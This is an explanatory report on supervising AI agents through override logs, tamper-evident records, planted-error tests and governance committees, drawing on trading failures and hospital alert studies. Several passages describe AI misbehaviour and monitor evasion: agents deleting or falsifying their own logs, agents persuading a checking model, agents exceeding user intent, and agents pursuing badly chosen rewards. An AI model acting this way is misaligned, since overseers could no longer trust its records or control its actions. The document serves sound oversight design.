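FINRA, which oversees American brokers, regards its rules as neutral about technology, so a broker that uses AI must still supervise its business. FINRA's 2026 oversight report also describes some risks specific to AI agents, which may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or take so many steps that it's hard to trace how they reached a result. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do, but firms could answer these questions very differently.

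The trading cases suggest, first, that an AI agent's limits should be somewhere the agent can't change or ignore them. Automatic controls cancelled, rejected or suspended about $418 billion of Citigroup's $444 billion order, while the 646 warnings that the trader could dismiss didn't stop any of it. IMDA also prefers to build limits into software. If the payment system rejects anything above £50 from the agent's login, the limit holds even when a customer has tricked the agent.

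Where the limit applies in the process also matters. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was in SMARS itself, and few controls applied between it and the market. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The retailer could make the same comparison at the point of payment, by checking each refund against a real order and stopping the agent if it tries to refund an order twice.

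Kerviel's case shows why it matters which quantity a limit applies to. The bank limited his net position, which he could shrink by inventing trades. Similarly, if the retailer capped weekend refunds after subtracting money customers had sent back, an agent that wrongly recorded repayments could keep paying refunds indefinitely without exceeding the cap. A cap on the total the agent pays out would be safer, because the agent can't reduce that total by adding entries.

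Temporary changes to a limit need an end date. Citigroup had a good reason to loosen its price control in March 2020, but not to leave it loose for two years. If the retailer's supervisor raises the refund cap after Christmas, the software could restore the old cap on a set day unless she renews the increase.

AI agents also need independent verification, as traders do, and Société Générale shows how easily people can think they have it when they don't. Dozens of employees checked Kerviel's trades, but many of the checks consisted of asking Kerviel. In July 2007 somebody asked the assistant who processed his trades about a discrepancy. The assistant worked for a separate division and was meant to be an initial check on Kerviel, but he asked Kerviel for the reason and passed on the answer unchanged. The checks finally worked when somebody telephoned a person who would know whether the trades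 were real.

The same goes for the refund agent, whose explanation of a decision may be plausible but wrong. A controller can check with the warehouse whether the goods came back. A review by a second copy of the same model is weaker evidence, because both copies may misread the complaint in the same way.

Companies can also learn from the warnings that people dismiss, even when they were right to dismiss them. A bank whose traders can get past hundreds of warnings with one click could count how often they override each type of warning, and how often they turn out to be right. If they are nearly always right, the threshold is probably too low and traders are learning to click past the warning. The same count would be useful for the controllers who approve the refund agent's larger payments.

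At Société Générale, the useful number was the total of alerts about one trader across all departments. A single alert gave little reason to suspect fraud, but anyone who saw several dozen would have had to explain why so many involved Kerviel. This is partly hindsight, because the inspectors knew whom to look for. The 74 alerts would also mean less if every busy trader had 60. A company has to know how many alerts are normal for its agents before it can treat a total as suspicious.

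Knight's emails failed in a more basic way. When software sends a message to twenty people, each may assume that another will read it. For every type of message an agent generates, the company should either name someone who must respond or accept that the message is only a record.

Naming an approver also helps, but the cases show that the approver needs something specific to check and the knowledge to check it. The SEC believes that Knight could have prevented its disaster by having a second technician approve the installation, which would have meant comparing eight servers with a list. Knight's chief executive did sign a statement about the firm's controls, but other people had described those controls incompletely, and the approval achieved nothing.

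The approver or monitor also needs a substitute who can do the job. Citigroup staff had "a general understanding" that another desk would take over when the usual team was away. That desk did take over on 2 May, but it didn't connect the alerts with the fall in the market. Anyone who stands in for the refund agent's usual controller should have handled refunds before.

### Where the comparison breaks down

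Trading firms can measure their mistakes unusually well, because shares have market prices and a trader has made or lost a definite amount by the end of the day. At 09:07 the Citigroup trader expected the risk system to show that the bank held about $1.1 billion more in shares than it owed. Instead it showed that the bank owed $800 million more than it held, a gap that was growing, and the trader knew at once that something was wrong.

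Many of the tasks that companies give to AI agents have no such number. If an agent summarises a contract and leaves out a clause, nothing may happen until the two companies have a dispute three years later. If it wrongly tells a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund and she believes it, the retailer's accounts will look slightly better. The retailer can easily add up the refunds it paid, but the total doesn't show how many customers the agent wrongly refused.

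A company can partly make up for this by having people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answer, as suggested earlier for keeping controllers in practice. It can also track how many complaints customers reopen. But a sample takes time and covers few cases, while a bank's product controller can compare every position in a heavily traded share with an outside price. Even on a trading desk, daily results don't always expose a problem, since Kerviel falsified his for more than a year.

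Trading losses are also easier to contain once someone has noticed them. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake but lost only $48 million, about 3.4%, because it could buy shares back. Knight could sell what it had bought, although on terrible terms. A firm can't make an offsetting trade after an agent deletes a customer's records or emails a confidential file to a stranger, so for actions like these, approval beforehand matters more than fast monitoring.

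Outsiders watch trading too. Exchanges reject orders that are too large, and a counterparty will deny a trade it never made. Eurex wrote to Société Générale with questions, though the bank did not use the warning. A company whose agent sorts job applications or edits an internal database may have nobody outside who can notice a mistake, so it has to create more of its own checks than a trading firm does.

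Traders and AI agents differ in what they can lose, but rewards can encourage harmful decisions by both. A trader can lose her job, her bonus and in some cases her freedom, while an AI agent can't suffer any of these losses. Fear of dismissal didn't stop Kerviel, though, and the inspectors believe that his fraud indirectly increased the bonus he could hope for. An agent doesn't want a bonus, but it can still pursue a badly chosen target, and FINRA warns in its report that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. A refund agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly might pay everyone or refuse everyone, depending on which ends the conversation sooner.

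Trading firms also use software that can't fear punishment. Nobody could punish Power Peg, so the SEC penalised the firm that left it on the servers. The fear that matters is the owner's and the supervisor's, and a company can preserve it by making them answer for the agent. But when an agent replaces a trader, the company loses the trader's own hesitation. A person about to sell $444 billion of shares might stop if she understood what she was doing, because the sale would end her career. The Citigroup trader didn't understand, and so was no more cautious at that moment than a program would have been.

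This suggests comparing an AI agent with a trading algorithm instead of a trader, but an agent is harder to test. Citigroup's algorithm divided up the mistaken order and carried it out exactly as the firm expected. Engineers can write down what such an algorithm should do with each input and test whether it does. An AI agent reads emails from customers, and nobody can list everything a customer might write. By testing the agent on last month's complaints, the retailer can learn a good deal about how it handles ordinary cases, but less about how it would handle a customer who has invented a new way to fool it. In this respect the agent is closer to a junior trader, who also meets situations that her training didn't cover.

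Copies of an agent can also fail together. If one of six traders misunderstands a new rule about dividends, the other five may well get it right, and one of them might notice the mistake. But if a retailer runs 200 copies of a refund agent on the same model and prompt, and the prompt misstates the returns policy, all 200 will misapply it at once. Comparing the copies with one another won't reveal the error, because they will all make the same one.

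Knight's last mistake was a small version of this. For the first part of the morning, seven servers handled their orders correctly and one didn't, and that difference was a clue. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven, which gave all eight the same fault. The team had assumed that the earlier version was safe but hadn't tested it with the new orders.

The retailer could avoid this by changing a few copies of an agent at a time and comparing their refunds with those from the unchanged copies before changing more. It should also test the version it plans to return to if the change goes wrong.

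## What does an override log record, and what can it show?

An override log records each decision a person makes about an AI agent's work, including who made it, when, why and on what evidence. A retailer needs one to investigate its refund agent the way regulators investigated Citigroup's mistaken order. They could reconstruct that order almost minute by minute, including which warnings the trader could see.

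The log is good evidence about a single refund but weaker evidence about how well people are checking the agent, because controllers will override fewer refunds if either the agent improves or they stop paying attention.

### What counts as an override?

If the controller accepts the £180 refund that the agent proposed for a broken coffee machine, the log records an approval. If she refuses the refund or cuts it to £30, the log records an override. If she escalates the case, the supervisor decides, and the log should link her entry to the supervisor's so that nobody counts the case twice.

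An interruption stops the agent while it is working, perhaps before it has proposed anything. The interruption may have nothing to do with an error, as Claude Code's users showed.

If the agent has already paid the £180 and the controller recovers £150 of it, she has still overridden the agent, but too late to stop the payment. The log should mark such corrections separately, because a month in which controllers blocked 50 bad refunds went better than one in which they reversed 50 after payment, though the number of overrides is the same.

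The log should also show whether the person approved a plan or a single action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. A controller might approve a plan to refund everyone who bought a faulty batch of heaters, and never see that the agent has looked up the wrong batch number.

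The approval screen affects what the log can record. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some agent products let a user edit an action before approving it, and others let the user attach comments. If the retailer's software offers only "approve" and "refuse", a controller who wants to pay £30 has to refuse the £180 and pay the £30 separately. The log then shows a refusal, although she agreed the customer was owed something.

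### What should an entry contain?

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance specialists usually ask for: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data and operation involved, the result of any policy check, and the time. The retailer needs a few more fields if it also wants to judge the controller's review.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
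|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Refund agent, version 14, including its model, prompt and settings | Whether a change in results followed an update |
| Proposed action | Refund £180 for a coffee machine | What would have happened without the controller |
| Evidence shown | Customer's message and photo on screen; delivery record available but not opened | What the controller could have known |
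| Person | Controller's staff number | Whom to ask about the decision |
| Time taken | Opened at 10:42:05, decided at 10:43:20 | Whether she had time to check |
| Decision and reason | Reduced to £30; "wrong amount", only the jug was broken | What the agent got wrong |
| Outcome | Customer accepted; no further complaint after 60 days | Whether the controller was right |

Without the evidence, an investigator can't tell a careless approval from one caused by a badly designed screen, but companies may be tempted to leave it out because it takes the most storage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't make the action's effects clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks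 routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in that script. If the log recorded only "user approved", any resulting damage would look like the user's mistake.

The reason field should show whether the objection is to one action or to the agent's whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this distinction for permission systems. A controller might refuse a refund because this customer already has a replacement, or because the agent should never refund opened food. An engineer needs to act on the second objection but probably not on the first.

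The software should write each entry when the decision happens. If the controller waits until Friday to explain Monday's decision, she may remember a better reason than the one she had. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about warnings. If staff log an objection only after the decision, the record shows that somebody heard it but not that it could have changed anything. The outcome is known only later, so the software should add it as a new entry and leave the original unchanged.

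The log also needs entries for approvals and for actions that no person reviewed, because the supervisor can't calculate any rates without them. Unreviewed actions are easy to miss. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an illustrative log from an email agent. A rule requires human approval once the agent has written an email, and a language model checks whether it has. If the model misses the email, nobody receives a request for approval, so there is no human decision to record. The sample log includes the model's verdict and the reason for it, so someone could find the mistake later.

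### Why shouldn't the agent keep its own log?

An agent that can write to its own log can omit events, record them incorrectly or delete entries. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Even without malicious intent, an agent told to free up disk space might delete last month's log because the file was large and nobody had opened it.

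The agent's description of its work can also mislead the person who reads it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own messages from the transcript before the second model sees it, so that the agent can't talk that model into a bad decision. The retailer's log should likewise let an auditor see what the agent did without relying on the agent's account.

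A hash chain is a common way to protect a log against undetected changes. For each entry, the software calculates a short code from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. Somebody outside the team should hold a copy of the latest code, or a person with enough access could rewrite the whole chain without detection.

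A hash chain can't show that an entry is missing if the software never wrote it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system of this type, acknowledges that the system protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the software running the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

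The retailer can easily get an outside log, because its payment provider already records every refund. If the agent's log shows 400 refunds for a weekend and the provider's shows 412, someone needs to explain the other 12. Comparing logs works less well for actions that leave no trace elsewhere, such as telling a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund. For those, the system that carries the messages should keep the record.

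*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers record the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This record can help an engineer find the cause of a mistake, but it can't confirm that an action happened, because the agent wrote it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

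A controller should be able to add a correction to her log entry, but neither she nor a supervisor whose bonus depends on the agent should be able to rewrite it.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month, and 200 of them are wrong. The table compares a careful reviewer with a tired one.

| | Careful reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
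| Wrong actions she overrides | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Sound actions she overrides by mistake | 98 of 9,800 (1%) | About 20 of 9,800 (0.2%) |
| Total overrides | 218 | About 60 |
| Override rate | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Wrong actions she misses | 80 | 160 |

If the careful reviewer gradually becomes the tired one, the override rate falls by almost three quarters while the number of mistakes that get through doubles. A manager who sees only the rate may conclude that the agent is improving and needs less supervision.

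The rate depends on three unknown numbers. If *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound actions she overrides by mistake, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log gives the override rate but not how many actions were wrong, what share of those the reviewer caught or how often she overrode sound ones, so very different months can have the same rate. If an update cuts the wrong actions from 200 to 20 and the careful reviewer works exactly as before, she catches 12 errors, misses 8 and overrides about 100 sound actions, which gives a rate of 1.1%. If instead the agent still gets 200 actions wrong, and the reviewer is tired enough to catch only 40% of them and override 0.3% of the sound ones, her rate is also 1.1%, but she misses 120 errors.

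Checking whether the overrides were justified doesn't solve the problem. About 55% of the careful reviewer's overrides were right, compared with 67% of the tired reviewer's, because the tired reviewer overrides only obvious mistakes.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate isn't proof of good oversight either, because the reviewer may be overriding sound decisions. A rate of zero is easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

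### Finding the errors that reviewers miss

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors in her work. Suppose the supervisor mixes 50 invented refunds, each with a known mistake, into the tired reviewer's queue, and she catches 10, for an estimated catch rate of 20%. A colleague then checks her 60 overrides of real refunds and finds that 40 were right. If she catches real errors as often as planted ones, those 40 are about a fifth of the wrong refunds, so there were about 200 and she missed about 160.

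This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 planted errors. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which would mean she missed between about 80 and 320 errors. Planting 200 would narrow the range of missed errors to between 110 and 230. But half the errors in her queue would then be fake, and seeing so many might make her more alert than usual.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the supervisor invents a £4,000 refund for a toaster, nearly everyone will catch it and the estimate will be too optimistic. Old mistakes that reached customers, with the names changed, are a better source. The software must cancel any planted refund that the reviewer approves, so that no money is paid out.

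Instead of inventing cases, the supervisor can have a second person review a random sample of real ones. Suppose the second reviewer checks 500 of the 9,940 refunds that the tired reviewer let through and finds 8 mistakes, or 1.6%. This also suggests that she missed about 160, with a similar margin of error. The supervisor should mix in some refunds that she blocked, so that the second reviewer doesn't know what she decided. At five minutes each, 500 reviews take nearly 42 hours. The second reviewer will miss some mistakes too, so the estimate will probably be low.

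Review times are easier to collect but prove less. An experienced controller may need only ten seconds for a simple case, and a long review may mean that she left her desk. Times are mainly useful for showing that a proper check didn't happen. If the log shows that she approved a refund two seconds after opening it, she didn't read the delivery record.

Reason codes can show changes that don't appear in the overall override rate. After an update, overrides for "wrong amount" might halve while those for "suspected fraud" double, leaving the total the same. The list of codes should be short enough to use under pressure, and the record should have space for a sentence of explanation. If controllers choose "other" for a third of their overrides, the list is missing reasons they need.

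Finally, the company can track what happened after each action. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for the code and analyses that AI systems produce inside AI companies. For a random sample of outputs, a company would record whether a person reviewed each one, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review or only once the output was in use. The paper rates the feasibility of this proposal as low to moderate. For the retailer, later evidence would include reopened complaints and goods that never came back. It would still miss customers who accepted a wrongful refusal because they didn't know how to object or feared that objecting would count against them.

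These methods measure something different from asking reviewers how careful they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with programmers, separates perceived oversight (how thorough the programmers thought they were), behavioural oversight (the checking researchers could observe) and effective oversight (whether the programmers found and fixed a planted defect).

### How closely do people check coding agents?

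The largest body of data on people overseeing agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The company linked users' requests into whole sessions and had Claude classify samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Experienced users relied on automatic approval more than new users did, but also interrupted more often. Anthropic based the automatic approval figures on people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions presumably find it useful, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

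Anthropic also looked at other companies' agents that run on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one. People seem to be less involved in the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

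Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. By itself, this drop would be as ambiguous as a falling override rate. But Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it more likely that the agent improved. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate isn't fully independent evidence.

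Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's individual permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, without giving a sample size for either. Claude may have started making safer requests, or users may have stopped reading them, but the two percentages don't show which.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Perhaps they read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth request to run a command. But people also reject workable plans because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

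The 97% covers only the requests that people still saw, and many requests never appear. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic tested attention directly with a planted error. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The replacement changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

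Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Based on the remaining figures, about 110 commands apparently got past both.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. The fall during a session is harder to dismiss, because a controller who approves refunds all day also faces a long run of mostly harmless requests.

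In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic says that in the missed cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Human overrides will also fall when software takes over most approvals, so a log needs to record the software's blocks as well as people's.

Independent studies are smaller but have similar findings. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always notice their own habits. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to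 write, delete or gain extra privileges. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission requests, depending on how the system handled permissions.

People who watch an agent and interrupt it may pay less attention to its formal requests for approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis for later research but does not test it. If it is right, a controller could look attentive in the interruption data but careless in the approval data.

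Less evidence is available about agents outside programming. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. If a company relied mainly on human evaluation but kept a poor record of how well people were checking, it would have little other evidence that the agent worked.

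### What happens when the log measures staff?

Controllers will soon realise that the log records their behaviour as well as the agent's. Ranking them by refunds processed per hour would discourage overrides, just as judging engineers by how many code changes they make discourages careful review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not harm a person's career when such targets are in place.

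A target for more overrides would encourage controllers to block sound refunds. Ranking controllers by how often a second reviewer agrees with them would discourage them from acting on suspicions they couldn't prove, and would favour the tired reviewer in the table above. If controllers could lose their bonuses over planted errors, they would warn one another about the fake cases, and the catch rate would no longer measure how well they spot real errors.

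The retailer could publish catch rates for whole teams and use individual results for training. It can't ignore a controller who misses nine planted errors out of ten, but the supervisor should first check the controller's workload and screen. If everyone on the late shift does badly, the shift itself is the more likely cause. In the scheme Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the independent supervisor would see who challenged a decision, but the public summary would leave out those names so that junior staff can object without being penalised. Reports to the retailer's governance committee could leave out controllers' names for the same reason.

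### How much to keep, and for how long

A complete log is also a collection of private information. The entry for the coffee machine might include the customer's address, bank details and a photograph of her kitchen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a log is a valuable target for attackers and that completeness conflicts with the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible. The retailer can hide bank details from most readers and record who opens each entry. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* suggests saving the strongest protection against tampering for the records that matter most. The retailer can apply it to payments and overrides instead of every order the agent looked up.

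Privacy law may require the retailer to erase a customer's data, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain, which is designed to expose missing entries. One solution is to store the customer's message and photograph separately and put only their hash codes in the chain. The retailer can then delete the originals without breaking the chain, and the log will still show that a controller reviewed a refund and what she decided.

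The retailer should keep the full evidence at least until a customer can no longer dispute the refund. After that, it could keep just the agent's version, the decision, the reason code, the time taken and the outcome. These would be enough to compare override rates from year to year, but not to check whether a particular override was right.

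## What does a governance committee receive, and what can it decide?

An override log can gain thousands of entries a month, too many for a committee to read in a two-hour meeting. Someone has to reduce them to a few pages that keep the important entries, and the committee needs the power to act on what it reads. Hospitals are the best-studied example, because they have spent years logging how doctors respond to automatic drug warnings and deciding which warnings to keep.

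### From one override to the committee's agenda

A customer buys a set of four garden chairs for £240 and returns one that arrived cracked. The agent proposes to refund the whole £240. A controller cuts the refund to £60 and picks "wrong amount" as her reason. The customer gets the right refund, but the agent will probably make the same mistake the next time someone returns part of a set.

Each week, an analyst who works for the supervisor collects the new overrides. He adds reopened complaints, limit breaches, stops and the payment provider's totals, because the overrides cover only cases a controller looked at.

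He then groups the entries by cause. The reason codes help, but "wrong amount" could mean a misprinted price or an agent that doesn't understand what a set is, and engineers would fix these differently. To tell them apart, he has to read the controllers' comments. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) tried giving this job to a language model. *Why do users override alerts?* describes how they selected 3,919 comments on eight hospital alerts, after discarding any that were empty, said only "n/a" or "ok", or seemed to contain a password.

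Next the analyst compares each group with a threshold. The committee should set its thresholds before it sees the figures, since after a bad month an owner can usually think of a reason why the limit was too strict. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that medical researchers register what counts as a pass before a trial begins, because otherwise people change the pass mark to fit the result.

The monthly report to the committee can be short if it contains:

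- overrides, complaints and limit breaches for each agent, with the number of actions behind every rate
- each group that crossed a threshold, its cause, and what the supervisor has done about it
- an estimate of the errors that controllers miss
- changes to the agent's model, prompt or limits since the last report
- earlier decisions that nobody has carried out yet
- the decision the supervisor wants from this meeting

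A review of hospital data systems, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, similarly advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. It suggests that they also track how many alerts staff see, whether staff can act on them, how long staff take, why they override, what happens to patients afterwards, and which staff bear most of the burden.

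Some cases can't wait for the monthly report. If a heater has burned somebody, a suspected fraud is under way, or a controller has tried to stop an agent and failed, the supervisor should phone the committee's chair that day. The supervisor can already halt her own agent, but she needs the chair for decisions she can't make herself, such as suspending another department's agent that shares the fault. The chair should be able to order that suspension alone, and the full committee should review it within a few days. A deputy should take these calls, with the same authority, when the chair can't be reached.

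### How an average can hide a fault

Suppose a larger retailer's agent proposes 20,000 refunds in March, 1,000 for each of the retailer's 20 product lines, and all of them go to controllers. On 1 March an engineer loaded a new price list, and since then the agent has treated every piece of garden furniture as a full set.

| Product line | Refunds proposed | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
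| Garden furniture | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| The other 19 lines together | 19,000 | 57 | 0.3% |
| Total | 20,000 | 177 | 0.9% |

If the report gives only the total, the committee sees 0.9%, which is below the 2% threshold, so nothing happens. The other lines dilute the figure so heavily that controllers would have to override 34% of the furniture refunds before the total reached 2%.

A breakdown by product line makes the fault obvious, but a monthly breakdown arrives late. By the time the committee meets on 15 April, the agent has proposed about 1,500 furniture refunds and controllers have overridden about 180 of them. If controllers catch 60% of the wrong refunds, they have missed another 120. Each of those was £180 too high, so the retailer has lost £21,600.

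A weekly trigger would be faster. The software could alert the supervisor as soon as any product line reaches five overrides in a week. At the normal rate of 0.3%, a line of this size has about three a month. Garden furniture has about four a day, so she would probably get the alert on 2 March. She would find that the overrides all had the same reason and began with the new price list, and she could stop the agent's furniture refunds that afternoon.

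A threshold of five overrides in a week on one line keeps false alarms rare. If overrides are independent of one another, that would happen by chance less than once a year across all 20 lines. A rule that alerted her when a line doubled its usual rate would produce too many false alarms. A normal line has less than one override a week, so two would trigger an alert. Across 20 lines, that would happen by chance about three times a week, and she would soon stop looking. A busier line would need a threshold higher than five.

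The analyst should divide the data not only by product line but also by the agent's version, the reason for the override, the type of customer and the shift, though each extra breakdown produces more false alarms. He should leave out refunds that no controller reviewed, since nobody could have overridden them. If the retailer's agent had also paid 60,000 small refunds by itself, including them would lower the override rate from 0.9% to 0.2%.

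Hospital records provide a real example of an average that conceals large differences between people. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the warnings. But 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half the warnings and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the other 544 overrode 70% on average. A committee that saw only the 78.2% might redesign the warning for everybody, whereas the breakdown might lead it to talk first to the 40 prescribers, who could be careless or could treat more patients with kidney disease.

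### Who sits on the committee, and what can it do?

Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, splits oversight of its alerts between two bodies. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of more than thirty people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, operational managers and technical analysts, who discuss how the alerts are working. A separate subcommittee governs requests for new alerts. The panel's members together know a great deal about why an alert misfires, but a group that large would struggle to agree on a deadline.

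Seven or eight members would be enough for the retailer's committee. The chair needs to be senior enough to overrule any agent's owner, and the committee needs people who understand consumer law, security, finance and the software. It should also include a working controller, who will know things that don't appear in any report. The owner should present his agent's results and answer questions, then leave the vote to others. The head of internal audit can attend but shouldn't vote.

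For the garden furniture, the committee has five options:

| Decision | What it might mean here | What the committee has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent resumes furniture refunds after passing a test on 50 sets | When the approval expires |
| Narrow | The agent refunds single items, and staff handle sets | Who puts the new limit into the software |
| Demand changes | Engineers test every price list before loading it | Who does the work, by when, and what happens if they don't |
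| Suspend | All refunds stop, because the same list may affect other lines | Who serves customers meanwhile, and what evidence would end the suspension |
| Retire | Staff take over refunds for good | Who removes the agent's access and keeps its records |

Narrowing will often be the best choice, because it removes the part that failed and keeps the rest. Committees may be tempted to demand changes instead, since the owner can agree without giving anything up. A demand works better if it sets out what will happen by default, such as "the agent loses its access to furniture orders on 30 April unless the engineers have passed the test". The owner then has to act to keep that access, and the committee doesn't have to remember to punish him.

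A lack of time limits what a committee can do. If the retailer has 200 agents and the committee meets for two hours a month, it has 36 seconds a month for each. It has to delegate oversight of the agents that book meeting rooms to their owners and spend its time on those that can move money or harm customers.

The committee also needs to decide what happens when it doesn't make a decision. Under the register described earlier, an agent stops on its expiry date unless someone renews it. If the committee cancels a meeting, agents due for renewal should therefore stop or get a short extension signed by the chair, so that no agent keeps running just because the committee didn't meet.

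### What hospitals learned from overridden alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts badly with another drug. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning, which hospitals call an override. This lets the order go ahead, whereas a controller overrides the refund agent to hold back a payment. In both cases a person has rejected the software's judgement, and the committee has to find out whether the person or the software was wrong.

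*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings. Doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the warnings, depending on the study. In most of the studies, reviewers also assessed the overrides and judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

Part of that spread comes from the type of warning. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy warnings, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. The results for drug interaction warnings are much harder to interpret. In two studies of intensive care units covering overlapping months in 2016, reviewers in one judged none of the overrides appropriate, while reviewers in the other judged 82% appropriate. Reviewers within a study generally agreed closely with each other, but each research team wrote its own criteria. A committee therefore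 has to review a sample of its own hospital's overrides instead of relying on another hospital's figure.

Inappropriate overrides seem to hurt patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked at this, but Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more adverse drug effects.

A high override rate can call for opposite decisions, and a committee that looks only at the rate can't tell which is right. In the study of kidney warnings, reviewers examined 289 overrides and found that only 29.4% were appropriate, so the hospital had good reason to keep the warning and find out why doctors ignored it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 warnings about 20 drugs and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Most of those warnings wasted doctors' attention. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant warnings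 across the whole system was probably higher.

#### Eleven alerts out of 1,500

Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for the worst alerts at Mayo Clinic. From January to June 2023, its hospital system had about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff. The study left out warnings about drug interactions and allergies, which other research covers well. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

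The team showed the worst alerts to the expert panel, which could explain most of them in one session. The most frequent alert was a warning to doctors that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took at home. Staff took no action on it 299,523 times out of 303,166. It appeared when doctors opened the medicine list before the pharmacists had finished with it, so it interrupted doctors about the pharmacists' work. Another alert, about suicide risk, was triggered by a past diagnosis, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission.

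The panel attributed four of the eight alerts with steady override rates to regulation or compliance. A hospital committee may agree that such an alert is useless and still be unable to remove it. Similarly, the retailer's committee can't vote to stop telling customers about their legal rights, however often customers skip the message.

Three of the 11 alerts had become much more frequent during the six months. One appeared when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Its frequency rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of overrides. The panel didn't recognise the alert. A technical group found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software.

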